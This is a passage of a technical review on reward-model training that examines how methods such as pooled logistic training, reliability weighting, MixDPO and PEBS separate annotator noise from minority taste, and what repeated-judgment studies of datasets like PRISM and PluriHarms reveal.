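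An annotator in a designed study may also care less about the task. In HH and PRISM, people judged answers to their own questions, whereas in a designed study everyone must judge answers to the same prompts. Someone who isn't buying a necklace may have no opinion about which version is better, so using shared prompts could produce more non-attitudes.

A developer can test how serious these problems are by giving the same annotators both rewrites and ordinary pairs, then using their weights from the rewrites to predict their votes on the ordinary pairs. If the ratios of the weights stay the same on the ordinary pairs but the votes are less consistent, unmeasured features are a likely cause, although ordinary answers may also be harder to compare. If the ratios change, the rewrites may have altered what the annotators paid attention to, or the measured features may be correlated in natural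 text with other features that affect the votes.

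## How do reward models divide disagreement between noise and taste?

Few preference datasets contain repeated votes or controlled rewrites, so most reward models divide disagreement by assumption. The developer decides what may differ between annotators or between votes, and training attributes the disagreement to whatever the developer left free. This matters most for an annotator who consistently wants something different from the majority:

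| What may vary | What everyone shares | How the model accounts for a consistent dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Reward and noise | Chance errors by typical annotators |
| The scale λ of each person or group | Reward | Low reliability |
| The reliability of each vote | Reward | A series of unrelated mistakes |
| A random multiplier on each vote | Reward | Weak preferences |
| How each person uses a rating slider | Ranking of answers | A flat response to quality |
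| The reward | Noise | A different taste |

### What pooled training learns

The standard reward model assumes that annotators don't differ in noise or taste. When they disagree, pooling their votes shrinks the estimated weights and can change which answer ranks highest. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, build on work by Siththaranjan and colleagues to show how the ranking can change. With unlimited data, pooled training ranks answers by their Borda count, the chance that a random annotator prefers an answer to a random alternative from the dataset. Shirali and colleagues compare this with the average reward across annotators, which they consider the natural goal for a single model that serves everyone.

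In one of their examples, two equally large groups assign these rewards to three answers:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Answer 2 has the highest average, but pooled training ranks answer 1 above it if the three answers appear equally often in the dataset. Halving everyone's λ reverses that ranking, although nobody's tastes have changed. The ranking also depends on how often each answer appears. If answer 3 makes up 2% of the data and the other two appear equally often, pooled training ranks answer 2 above answer 1, but at 4% the order reverses.

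Pooling can also favour an answer that few people like much. Suppose a third of annotators strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. With the rewards Shirali and colleagues chose, the medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it wins 50.3% of votes against either alternative, so pooled training ranks it first. They found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. The option with the highest Borda count was only the second or third choice of each political group.

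Shirali and colleagues also show that no method can recover the average reward from anonymous votes. Knowing which pairs of votes came from the same person allows an approximate correction. If every type of user voted on every pair of responses, a developer could train the language model directly and reach the right answer with unlimited data, but only by discarding every pair on which the types disagree.

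Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show in *The Sign Estimator* that pooled training gives a weighted average of annotators' taste weights if the differences in features are normally distributed. An annotator's share in that average depends on the typical variance of her votes, p(1 − p), where p is her probability of choosing option A. Decisive annotators have a low variance, so pooled training gives them less weight.

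We can compare two annotators whose estimated weights, θ = λβ, have sizes of 1 and 5, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared weights and the features have a standard deviation of 1. The average variance of their votes is about 0.21 and 0.075, so the second annotator has about 1.8 times as much influence as the first, instead of five times as much. As the size of θ grows further, the variance falls in inverse proportion, and the annotator's influence levels off at just under twice that of the annotator with size 1. Aouad and colleagues' claim that pooled training ignores the most decisive users in the limit is therefore too strong under their own assumptions.

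Aouad and colleagues regard this discount as a bias because their model gives everyone the same noise, so a larger θ means a stronger preference. But if the two annotators care equally and one chooses more carefully, they should have equal influence. Pooled training gives the careful annotator 1.8 times the influence of the other, which is closer to equal than the five times given by the average that Aouad and colleagues want to recover.

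As a remedy, Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which chooses scores that agree with as many votes as possible and ignores how lopsided the votes are. If tastes are spread symmetrically around their average, the answer with more votes also has the higher average utility, so the method recovers the direction of the average weights. They tested it on simulated people calibrated to real users, without assuming symmetry. The angle between the estimated and true average weights fell from 63° to 41°, and the share of comparisons on which the model disagreed with the population from 12% to 8%.

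The sign estimator can still fail when a minority has much stronger preferences than the majority. Suppose 70% of people prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 10, a version of an example that Aouad and colleagues use against pooled training. The average favours B by 2.3, but A receives 51% of the votes, so the sign estimator also chooses A. Noise can also cause the option most people prefer to lose the vote. If 55% of annotators prefer A but choose it only 55% of the time because they are tired, and the other 45% choose B 99% of the time, A receives only 31% of the votes.

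### One reward and varying reliability

Liu, Lu and Sun, who let λ vary with characteristics such as age, education and experience with language models, take the scale model from Fiebig and colleagues. But instead of drawing λ at random, they write it as

λ(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ·ψ(x)

where x describes the annotator, ψ₀ and ψ are functions that the developer chooses in advance, and γ contains the effects to be estimated. This resembles a heteroscedastic logit, except that λ is a sum and not an exponential, so it can fall to zero or below.

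Their identification condition is that ψ₀ cannot be zero for every annotator. Because ψ₀ has a fixed coefficient of 1, it sets the unit for λ, which the votes alone don't determine. If ψ₀ is 1 for everyone, an annotator with none of the characteristics in ψ has λ = 1. Fixing the unit makes the estimates unique but adds no information about noise. Setting ψ₀ to 2 instead would double λ and halve the reward weights, with the same fit.

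The choice of ψ₀ also fixes the sign of the reward, so a constant is safer than an annotator characteristic. On the PRISM data, Liu, Lu and Sun set ψ₀ to the first characteristic in their list. If a developer picks a characteristic that lowers λ, its coefficient must still be +1, so the model can fit the votes only by reversing the reward and giving most annotators a negative λ.

Estimating λ and the reward together is hard because the model multiplies them. But if we hold λ fixed, finding the reward weights is an ordinary logistic regression, and if we hold the reward fixed, finding γ is a similar problem. The algorithm alternates between small steps that improve the reward weights and small steps that improve γ. Liu, Lu and Sun prove that it converges towards the true values as the data grow, provided it starts close enough to them, and they derive confidence intervals for both sets of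 estimates. In simulations, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Half of the simulated annotators had a negative λ, but all shared one reward, so the simulations test the algorithm without testing its assumption that annotators share a reward.

For the real data, they turned the ratings from the first turn of each PRISM conversation into 42,306 pairs. These are some of the estimated effects on λ, each relative to a baseline group:

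| Characteristic | Effect on λ |
|---|---|
| Aged 55–64 | +0.283 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | +0.203 |
| Located in the United States | +0.158 |
| Fluent in English | +0.009 |
| Unsure whether they have used a language model | −0.079 |

Liu, Lu and Sun interpret higher values as greater rationality. Their intervals are probably too narrow (0.277 to 0.289 for the oldest group in the table), because the calculation treats the pairs as independent. Each of the 1,500 participants supplied about 28 pairs on average, and each participant's age is the same across all their votes.

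They also used the estimated uncertainty to choose among many candidate answers, picking the one with the highest lower confidence bound on the reward instead of the highest estimated reward. A separate reward model gave the cautious choices higher scores in 17 of 20 comparisons. But both methods used the same reward estimate, so this doesn't show that letting λ vary made the estimate better.

### How dissent becomes unreliability

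Another possible explanation for the PRISM estimates is that people in their late fifties have tastes closer to the shared reward than younger people do.

Suppose the shared reward gives a weight of 1 to coverage and 1 to brevity. One annotator values coverage as much as everyone else but prefers detail, so her weights are 1 and −1, and she chooses with little noise (λ = 3). Another annotator clicks at random. They judge pairs that differ by one unit on each feature, with all four combinations equally common:

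| Answer A compared with B | Difference in shared reward | Dissenter picks A | Random clicker picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers more, briefer | +2 | 50% | 50% |
| Covers more, longer | 0 | 99.8% | 50% |
| Covers less, briefer | 0 | 0.2% | 50% |
| Covers less, longer | −2 | 50% | 50% |

A model with one shared reward can only multiply the numbers in the second column by λ. In the middle rows those numbers are zero, so the model predicts 50% for any λ. In the top and bottom rows, the dissenter's two preferences cancel out, so she chooses A half the time. The best-fitting λ is therefore zero for both annotators, although one of them is almost perfectly predictable.

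Geometrically, the model projects the annotator's weights onto the shared ones, and (1, −1) is at right angles to (1, 1). Smaller differences in taste also lower the estimate. Suppose the feature differences are independent and follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. Annotators with these weights would then receive the following values of λ, however many votes they cast:

| Annotator's weights λβ on coverage and brevity | Fitted λ |
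|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 3.0 |
| 3 and 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 and −1 | 0.5 |
| 3 and −3 | 0 |
| 1 and −3 | −0.5 |

The annotator in the second row values good coverage as strongly as the one in the first and doesn't mind brevity, but she appears less than a third as reliable. In the last row, λ is negative. Liu, Lu and Sun describe an annotator with a λ of zero or less as showing "non-expert or even adversarial behavior", but this annotator wants fuller and much longer answers and votes accordingly.

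Liu, Lu and Sun estimate λ from background characteristics, so in their model the projection applies to groups. A group would look unreliable if its members all preferred detail, or if it were split evenly between people who firmly prefer detail and people who firmly prefer brevity.

### Weighting annotators and votes

Other methods estimate reliability and give unreliable votes less weight. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) assume that each pair of responses, A and B, has a hidden true preference, which may be a tie. Each annotator has a table of her probabilities of voting for A, B or a tie, given each possible true preference. The algorithm estimates the true preferences from the votes, estimates everyone's table from those preferences, uses the tables to improve the preference estimates, and repeats. An annotator's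 reliability is her average probability of matching the presumed true preference.

On MultiPref, the 227 annotators had an average reliability of 0.646. The method classified 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% when every vote counted equally. Huang and colleagues removed the ties before training and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. With four equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair would get a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-one pair 0.59. Training this way raised Llama 3 8B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered Qwen2.5 7B's from 78.2% to 77.1%.

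Huang and colleagues say that the hidden preference is a statistical summary and is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer". But their reliability score measures agreement with that summary, so an annotator who consistently holds minority preferences will tend to score badly. Removing ties may also remove many of the pairs on which annotators' values differ most.

The researchers had no annotator identifiers for a second dataset, HelpSteer2, so they used each rating's position in the record instead, acknowledging that these positions don't identify real people. The estimated reliabilities still ranged from 0.479 to 0.699, and training with them improved results on most measures. A better benchmark score therefore doesn't show that a method has correctly identified which people are reliable.

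*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) estimates the reliability of each vote instead of each person. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely the model has become to give it since training began.

Their method gives every vote a weight, w, between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's choice, the method replaces it with

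wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)

Suppose an annotator chose B and the model gives B a probability of 0.1. At w = 1 the formula leaves this at 0.1, at w = 0.5 the vote carries no information, and at w = 0 the probability becomes 0.9, as if she had chosen A. A penalty keeps w at 1 for votes that match the model's prediction or differ from it only mildly. But the penalty levels off, so w can fall to 0 when a vote differs strongly from the prediction, and training then counts that vote for the other side.

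Luo and colleagues prove that a single vote provides little evidence of whether it is reliable. Suppose a developer knew the true scores and assumed at the outset that a vote was as likely to be reversed as genuine. She would still misclassify about 12% of votes on a pair of answers whose scores differ by 2. To identify every reversed vote among 20,000, she would need score differences of roughly 10, at which an annotator would almost never choose the worse answer by chance.

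In simulations where only votes on very easy pairs were reversed, the method found 95% of the reversed votes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the others. It did much worse when the reversals depended on a feature of the answers, as they would if a minority had a different taste. In that case, the error in the estimated direction was 0.566, compared with 0.591 for ordinary logistic training and 0.153 with correct labels.

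Luo and colleagues tested their method on a real language model after randomly reversing 10% to 30% of the votes. A separate reward model scored the resulting model's answers above those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels 53% to 55% of the time. But the method found only about 30% of the reversed votes, and at most half of the votes it flagged had been reversed. The researchers had tuned it to reduce the weight of suspicious votes without reversing them, which seems wise given that accuracy. The method's answers also won 52.8% of the time when no votes had been reversed, so some of the benefit must come from something other than finding errors.

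Random reversals are an easy case because they have no pattern. An annotator who prefers detail may contradict the majority 200 times for the same reason, but a method that estimates each vote separately cannot detect this pattern. If it reversed all the votes of a 30% minority, a 70–30 split would become unanimous.

### A random multiplier

In MixDPO, Imai and colleagues also keep one reward, but multiply the difference in scores by a random positive number drawn separately for each comparison. They learn this number's distribution, either lognormal or gamma, during training. They interpret the number as the strength of the preference, but it is λ in this report's notation, so it could equally represent how carefully the annotator chose.

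Because the multiplier for any particular vote is unknown, the model averages the logit curve over all possible multipliers, which changes the curve slightly. For example, with a lognormal multiplier that has an average of 1 and the spread Imai and colleagues start from, the predicted probabilities for score differences of 1, 2 and 4 are 71%, 83% and 94%. A fixed multiplier of 0.8 gives 69%, 83% and 96%. These predictions are so similar that, unless the model links votes by the same person, the data provide little evidence about whether preference strength really varies.

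Averaging does change how training responds to votes that contradict the model. We can measure a vote's pull by how fast the logarithm of its probability rises as the score difference moves in its favour. A vote against a score difference of 4 has a pull of 0.77 with the fixed multiplier and 0.44 with the random one, because a low multiplier could explain the vote. The smaller pull makes training less sensitive to mistakes, but it reduces the influence of dissenters by the same amount. Since the multiplier is always positive, the model can represent a dissenter's vote only as a weak preference for the answer she rejected.

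Imai and colleagues report that MixDPO improved the overall performance of a small model, Pythia-2.8B, by 11.2 points. They also tried to check whether it preserves the preferences of different groups in PRISM. For each group, they measured how much more probable the trained model made the chosen answer than the rejected one. This margin, averaged with equal weight for each group, was larger than with ordinary DPO. But a margin can grow when a model becomes more certain about comparisons it already ranked correctly. To find out whether minorities gained, a developer would need to count how many more of their choices the model predicted correctly.

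### Correcting how people use a slider

Raj's method, PEBS, addresses differences in how people rate answers. It fits a straight line for each person that converts a shared reward model's scores into that person's ratings. The offset shows how generous someone is, and the slope shows how far their ratings move when the model's score changes. To avoid relying too heavily on a few ratings, PEBS pulls each person's slope and offset towards the average, more strongly when the estimates are less certain.

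On PRISM's 100-point scale, this reduced the typical prediction error by 8.58%, from 25.5 points with one line for everybody to 23.3. The two methods were equally accurate (68.34%) at predicting which of two answers a person preferred, as Raj's proof about positive slopes implies.

Most of the gain came from the offsets. Adjusting the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, while adjusting the slopes alone reduced it by 0.74%. The offsets still helped after Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that the scores carried no information, which suggests that PEBS mainly captured how generously each annotator rates.

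The slopes have the same problem as λ in a model with a shared reward. If the features are independent and have equal variance, the dissenter whose weights are 1 and −1 has a slope of zero. Her ratings might run from one end of the slider to the other, but they would be uncorrelated with the shared score, and PEBS would predict nearly the same rating for every answer. Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes on PRISM to differences in values between people. That variation could also reflect stable habits in using the slider, or differences in how strongly people feel.

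Raj also tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English could replace the individual estimates. Only gender had a statistically reliable effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets. This casts some doubt on using demographic characteristics to estimate reliability on the same dataset, although a slider slope is not the same quantity as λ.

### A reward for each person

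Personalised reward models, such as the one in *In-Context Reward Adaptation*, let annotators' tastes differ but assume that all annotators are equally noisy. P-GenRM, another personalised model, groups users around prototypes when it makes predictions. Raj reports that it predicts PRISM ratings more accurately than PEBS in a matched test. Such models can represent the dissenter correctly, with a weight of 1 on coverage and −1 on brevity.

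They make the opposite mistake with noisy annotators. An annotator who shares the majority's tastes but has a λ of 0.2 will seem to care a fifth as much about everything. This does little harm when the model chooses answers for her, because it still ranks them as she would, but her preferences will count for less if the developer averages people's rewards.

An annotator who clicks at random can also appear to have consistent tastes. Suppose an annotator casts 100 votes without reading, on pairs that differ independently by one unit on each of ten features. The estimated weight on each feature will have a standard error of about 0.2, and there is a 37% chance that at least one of the ten weights will be more than two standard errors from zero (above 0.4 or below -0.4). Among 1,000 such annotators, about 370 would appear to have a definite liking or dislike for something, such as warm or formal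 answers.

The problem is worse for language reward models, which usually have thousands of features. Even in PEBS, which fits only two numbers per person, individual lines fitted without the pull towards the average needed about 20 ratings from each person to predict new ratings better than a common line. The pull reduced that number to 5.

Pulling estimates towards the average reduces real differences between people as well as those caused by noise. Raj found that it improved predictions for 71.9% of people and worsened them for the rest. It most affects people who have supplied few ratings, so if minorities are less well represented in the data, a developer may treat their unusual tastes as noise.

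### What the mistakes cost

These errors can affect a language model. Suppose 70 annotators give a weight of 1 to both coverage and brevity, while 30 give 1 to coverage and −1 to brevity. The average weights are 1 for coverage and 0.4 for brevity. A method that ignores the 30 annotators' votes as unreliable will learn a weight of 1 for both instead.

If the language model adds one unit of coverage and loses 1.5 units of brevity, the change is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 by the average weights, so the model should make it. The reward model trained without the dissenters scores the same change at 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the language model learns to leave the extra material out.

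If the 30 annotators instead click at random, treating them as people with their own tastes does little damage to the average. Once they have cast enough votes, their estimated weights are close to zero, so the average weights on coverage and brevity both become 0.7 and the trade-off between the two stays the same.

Careless people often follow a simple rule, though, which is easy to apply consistently. Suppose the 30 always pick whichever answer looks longer, so their estimated weights are 0 on coverage and −3 on brevity. If the developer treats this as a taste, the average weights become 0.7 and −0.2. The language model then learns to prefer longer answers for their own sake, although everyone who read the answers wanted shorter ones.

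Ordinary pooled training would do better in this case because it discounts decisive annotators. With normally distributed features, it would still favour brevity, with about a fifth of the weight it gives coverage. A method that measures reliability by agreement with the majority would do better still, since it would exclude the people who always pick the longer answer. But it would also exclude the 30 who read every answer and like detail, because they disagree with the majority too.

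## What do repeated judgments by the same annotator show?

Repeated judgments by the same annotator can help separate carelessness from minority tastes, which comparing annotators with the majority can't do. An annotator who reads both answers and likes detail should pick the longer one again when she sees the same pair a month later, whatever other people choose.

A second vote also helps with the three populations that each gave answer A 70% of the vote, which single votes could not tell apart. Suppose everyone judges the same pair again, having forgotten the first vote but not changed their tastes:

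| Population | How people choose | Same answer twice | Covariance of the two votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared leaning | Everyone chooses A with probability 0.7 | 58% | 0 |
| Firm disagreement | 70% always choose A and 30% always choose B | 100% | 0.21 |
| Unequal noise | Half choose at random and half choose A with probability 0.9 | 66% | 0.04 |

Someone who chooses A with probability p gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². When p is 0.7, this is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. In the population with unequal noise, the probability of giving the same answer twice is 0.5 for half the people and 0.82 for the other half, which averages 0.66.

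If a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0, the covariance is the share of people who choose A both times minus 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, the share we would expect if the votes were unrelated. The momentary noise in one vote is unrelated to the noise in the other, so the covariance includes only the variance of p between people. The total variance of a single vote is 0.21 in all three populations. All of it is momentary in the first population, all of it is stable in the second, and about a fifth is stable in the third.

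A developer can see this without a huge sample. If people didn't differ, the estimated covariance would have a standard error of about 0.007 with 1,000 people and 0.02 with 100.

However, stable variance doesn't prove that people disagree. In the population with unequal noise, nobody prefers B, and the stable variance arises because some people choose A more reliably than others. A population in which a fifth of people prefer B can produce the same figures. If 80% of people choose A with probability 0.8 and 20% choose it with probability 0.3, A again gets 70% of the vote, 66% of people repeat their answer, and the covariance is 0.04.

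To show disagreement, a developer has to find people who reliably choose B as well as people who reliably choose A. A third vote from each person hardly helps, because about 6.3% of people would choose B all three times if nobody preferred B, and 7.5% would if a fifth of them did. The gap is clearer after ten votes, when 2.7% and 7.7%, respectively, would have chosen B at least eight times. Few annotators would tolerate judging one pair ten times, so it is more practical to look for the same reversal on several pairs that share a feature, such as a difference in length.

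Repeated judgments also cannot separate λ from β, because they depend only on the product of the two. The first annotator in the necklace example chooses the long answer 75% of the time, so she agrees with herself 62.5% of the time, whichever values of λ and β produce the 75%.

A model can predict her votes more accurately than her 62.5% self-agreement rate. A model that always predicted the long answer would be right 75% of the time. Its accuracy is higher because each prediction is compared with only one noisy vote, while her self-agreement compares two.

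### Having no opinion, or forming one on the spot

Long before researchers trained language models on human votes, they worried about people who answer questions without having an opinion. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with their own answers at other times. This suggested that many of them had no stable attitude for a survey to measure. The psychologist Jon Krosnick later explained that such people answer because they want to cooperate or to avoid appearing ignorant.

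Weak correlation can also arise when everyone has an opinion. Suppose a question divides people evenly and 68% give the same answer twice. Perhaps 36% have firm views, evenly split, and the other 64% choose at random each time. Or perhaps everyone has a view but votes for it only 80% of the time. A developer would want to discard most of the first population's votes and keep all of the second's, yet both populations produce the same results with two or three votes per person. A fourth vote distinguishes them. In the first population, 24% of people would choose each answer twice, compared with only 15% in the second.

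An annotator may also form a view of a pair only while reading it, from whatever the wording brings to mind. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. Ghafouri and colleagues give the classic example of a medical treatment, which people judge differently when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate. Another example is preference reversal, in which people choose A over B but score B higher when they rate the two separately.

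Repeating a question in the same words may not reveal a constructed preference, because the wording brings the same considerations to mind again. Here are four invented annotators who judge one pair twice, either with the same prompt or with a prompt that means the same thing:

| Annotator | Same answer twice, same wording | Same answer twice, different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Has no opinion | 50% | 50% |
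| Has a weak preference (chooses A 75% of the time) | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Has a firm preference (chooses A 95% of the time) | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Follows the wording (chooses A 95% of the time with one version and 5% with the other) | 90.5% | 9.5% |

An annotator who consistently reads "helpful" to mean "informative" could also score highly in both columns, so self-agreement doesn't show what she is judging.

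Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types. Non-attitudes carry no information about values, and constructed preferences carry some. Measurement artifacts come from problems such as misunderstanding the task or not reading. Genuine preferences carry the most information, though they include views a person hasn't fully settled.

### Searching existing datasets for inconsistency

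Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in PRISM and in *PluriHarms*, a dataset for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. They used a language model's numerical representations of the prompts to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found inconsistency in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

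They also report that the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. This is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%, but close to the rate of about 55% in a larger set of pairs from their appendix. In that set, the rate stays between 54% and 55% however similar the prompts are. If people were rating the same thing again, their ratings should differ less as the prompts become more alike. At the main similarity threshold, the set contains 43,933 pairs, close to the 42,306 pairs of competing answers in PRISM's opening turns. Many of these pairs may therefore be different answers to one prompt, which a participant would have good reason to rate differently.

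Similar doubts apply to some of the 136 inconsistent pairs. Almost all of them had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. Ghafouri and colleagues then kept the 44 cases in which the same model had produced both answers, and sorted them by hand:

| Type | Cases | Example | Ratings by one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
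| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection isn't a good person | 63 and 85 |

These percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because the 44 cases include only people who contradicted themselves, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 100 annotators have no opinion and 900 have a preferred answer, which they choose 90% of the time. On a second vote, about 50 of the first group and 162 of the second would change their answer, so about three quarters of the people who contradicted themselves would have a clear preference.

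Ghafouri and colleagues also sorted the cases by content, considering the kind of prompt, the quality of the answer, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks. They take this strong association as evidence that their categories are meaningful, but it mostly follows from their own rules, because they had decided that greetings give no plausible basis for a preference. Someone might well dislike a cheerful "Hi there!" on one day and not mind it on another. Her ratings alone would look the same whether she had no view of greetings or a view that depended on her mood.

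It is also unclear whether people gave the 44 pairs of ratings at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as coming from different occasions. But after the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two answers from the same model to the same message, and the model could sometimes produce the same text twice. One of the 44 prompts thanks the model for "very helpful advice", and another asks whether it wants to change the topic. A person is more likely to have sent such a message once and rated two identical replies together than to have sent it in two separate conversations. The times of the ratings would show whether this happened.

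If people did see the identical replies together, the differences may reflect the slider more than their opinions. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a score of exactly 50. Participants couldn't see the number, so they are unlikely to have landed on the midpoint that often by hand. Perhaps some rated one reply and left the other slider in the middle.

Kirk and colleagues, who built PRISM, found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once, usually because two related models had given it in the same turn. They did not select these cases for inconsistency. The repeated ratings differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8, and by 6.25 or less in three quarters of cases. By contrast, when different people rated the same answer to the same prompt, the gap between the highest and lowest rating averaged 35.4 points.

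The comparison suggests that people differ from each other far more than from themselves, but it probably exaggerates the contrast. Some answers had up to eight raters, and the range of ratings tends to grow with the number of raters. People can also easily give two identical texts the same score when both are on one screen. The small differences between those scores show that participants could place the slider fairly precisely, but not that they would give the same rating a month later.

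### Similar prompts are not repeats

PluriHarms contains no true repeats, since each person rated each prompt once. The 673 pairs of ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the two prompts made equivalent requests in three of these pairs and that one prompt was more harmful in the other four. Some difference is to be expected, because Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two.

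The count of 240 inconsistencies does not account for this. By the definitions in Ghafouri and colleagues' appendix, in about 106 of the 240, someone rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. The main text defines these categories differently, but its definitions would imply more than 240 inconsistencies.

Their stricter analysis found 78 strong inconsistencies, or 12% of the 673. In 47 of these, someone's ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. In the other 31, someone rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

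Ghafouri and colleagues interpret large differences between ratings of equivalent prompts as a sign of constructed preferences. Wording does seem to have affected the ratings of the reactor prompts, because the average was 15 points higher for the version about overriding controls. But perhaps some raters saw a real difference in intent between overriding controls and maximising power.

The two prompts about finding weaknesses in software had almost the same average rating, 48 and 49, yet 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. The differences must have gone in both directions and largely cancelled out. They could reflect stable personal reactions to particular phrases, or people's ratings might have varied just as much if they had rated one prompt twice. To find out, a developer would need the same people to rate each prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues tested reworded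 prompts in a further survey of only 15 people, and two of them (about 13%) rated equivalent items at least 15 points apart.

### Are inconsistent annotators more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases the overall verdict, because less consistent annotators are systematically more permissive and the effect does not cancel out as random error would. When they split the PluriHarms annotators into two halves by inconsistency, the more consistent half rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

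This analysis, however, measures inconsistency across different prompts on the same theme, not across repeated ratings of the same item. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated how much the ratings varied within a theme and divided this by the variation they would expect in the same number of prompts drawn at random from everything that annotator had rated. They counted a ratio well below 1 as consistent.

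Prompts about privacy can range from harmless to alarming, and Li and colleagues deliberately varied the level of harm. An annotator who notices these differences will have a higher ratio than one who rates every privacy prompt at 70, so the measure may partly penalise annotators for noticing them.

The upper limit of the scale causes another problem. Suppose an annotator rates ten prompts 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, with the five mildest in one theme and the five most severe in another. Her ratio is 0.27 in both themes. A stricter annotator adds 30 points to every rating but can't go above 100, so she gives the severe prompts 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. The stricter annotator's ratio is 0.12 in the severe theme and averages 0.24 over both themes. She would count as more consistent, although both annotators follow the same ordering and neither contradicts herself. Strictness can therefore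 lower the ratio by itself, though this example doesn't show how much of the 13.2-point gap comes from the limit of the scale.

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether removing inconsistent annotators would change majority verdicts. They repeatedly drew five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Their headline result is that filtering changes the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. According to their appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed when they used only the more consistent half of annotators, and another 11 changed when they used only the less consistent half. The headline figure may combine the two, since they total 28, or 18.7%.

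Some changes would also occur if Li and colleagues divided annotators at random. They aimed to draw 64% of the prompts from the three middle levels of harm, where a few points can move a rating across the threshold. A comparison with random halves would show how many of the 17 changes are related to inconsistency.

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict each annotator's ratio from age, education, politics, psychological traits and other characteristics. None had a clear effect. Differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variance, and differences between annotators for about a ninth. They conclude that developers can't screen out inconsistent people in advance and that "bad annotators" don't explain the inconsistencies, which they say persist among people who pass attention checks. The result is a good reason not to use demographics in place of measuring reliability.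 But it is weak evidence about carelessness, because the ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their own judgments and careless people may come from every demographic group.

### Studies that asked people again

Few studies plan for annotators to judge the same item more than once. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of papers in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language processing. Only 56 of more than 80,000 papers reported test–retest reliability, the agreement between a person's judgments of the same item at different times. Most teams check whether different annotators agree, which is less useful when the task is subjective.

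The few available retests show that self-agreement depends heavily on the question. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), experts marked errors in AI-written descriptions of video clips, then marked 90 of the descriptions again. Their self-agreement is reported as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For descriptions in Italian, kappa was 0.66 for wording that sounded too English but only 0.19 for a missing name. When the experts had marked a missing name in the first round, they marked it again only a third of the time.

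The experts' low self-agreement on missing names probably doesn't mean that they lacked an opinion, since judging whether a description leaves out a name is largely a matter of noticing. They may have overlooked the problem on one of the two passes. Low self-agreement can therefore reflect inattention as well as non-attitudes. The figure is also imprecise because it rests on only 26 marks.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses a task closer to comparing AI answers. Annotators judged how alike two responses were in form, in meaning and overall, on a five-point scale. After a substantial delay, they judged some pairs again with the responses in reverse order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, depending on the question. Correlations between different annotators ranged from 0.45 for meaning to 0.69 for form.

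These results suggest that annotators have stable but different ideas of what makes two texts alike. The results would be more convincing if both comparisons used the same measure. An average change of 0.3 points is small if people use the whole five-point scale, but not if they rate nearly everything 1 or 2. People may also be more consistent about whether two answers are alike than about which they prefer.

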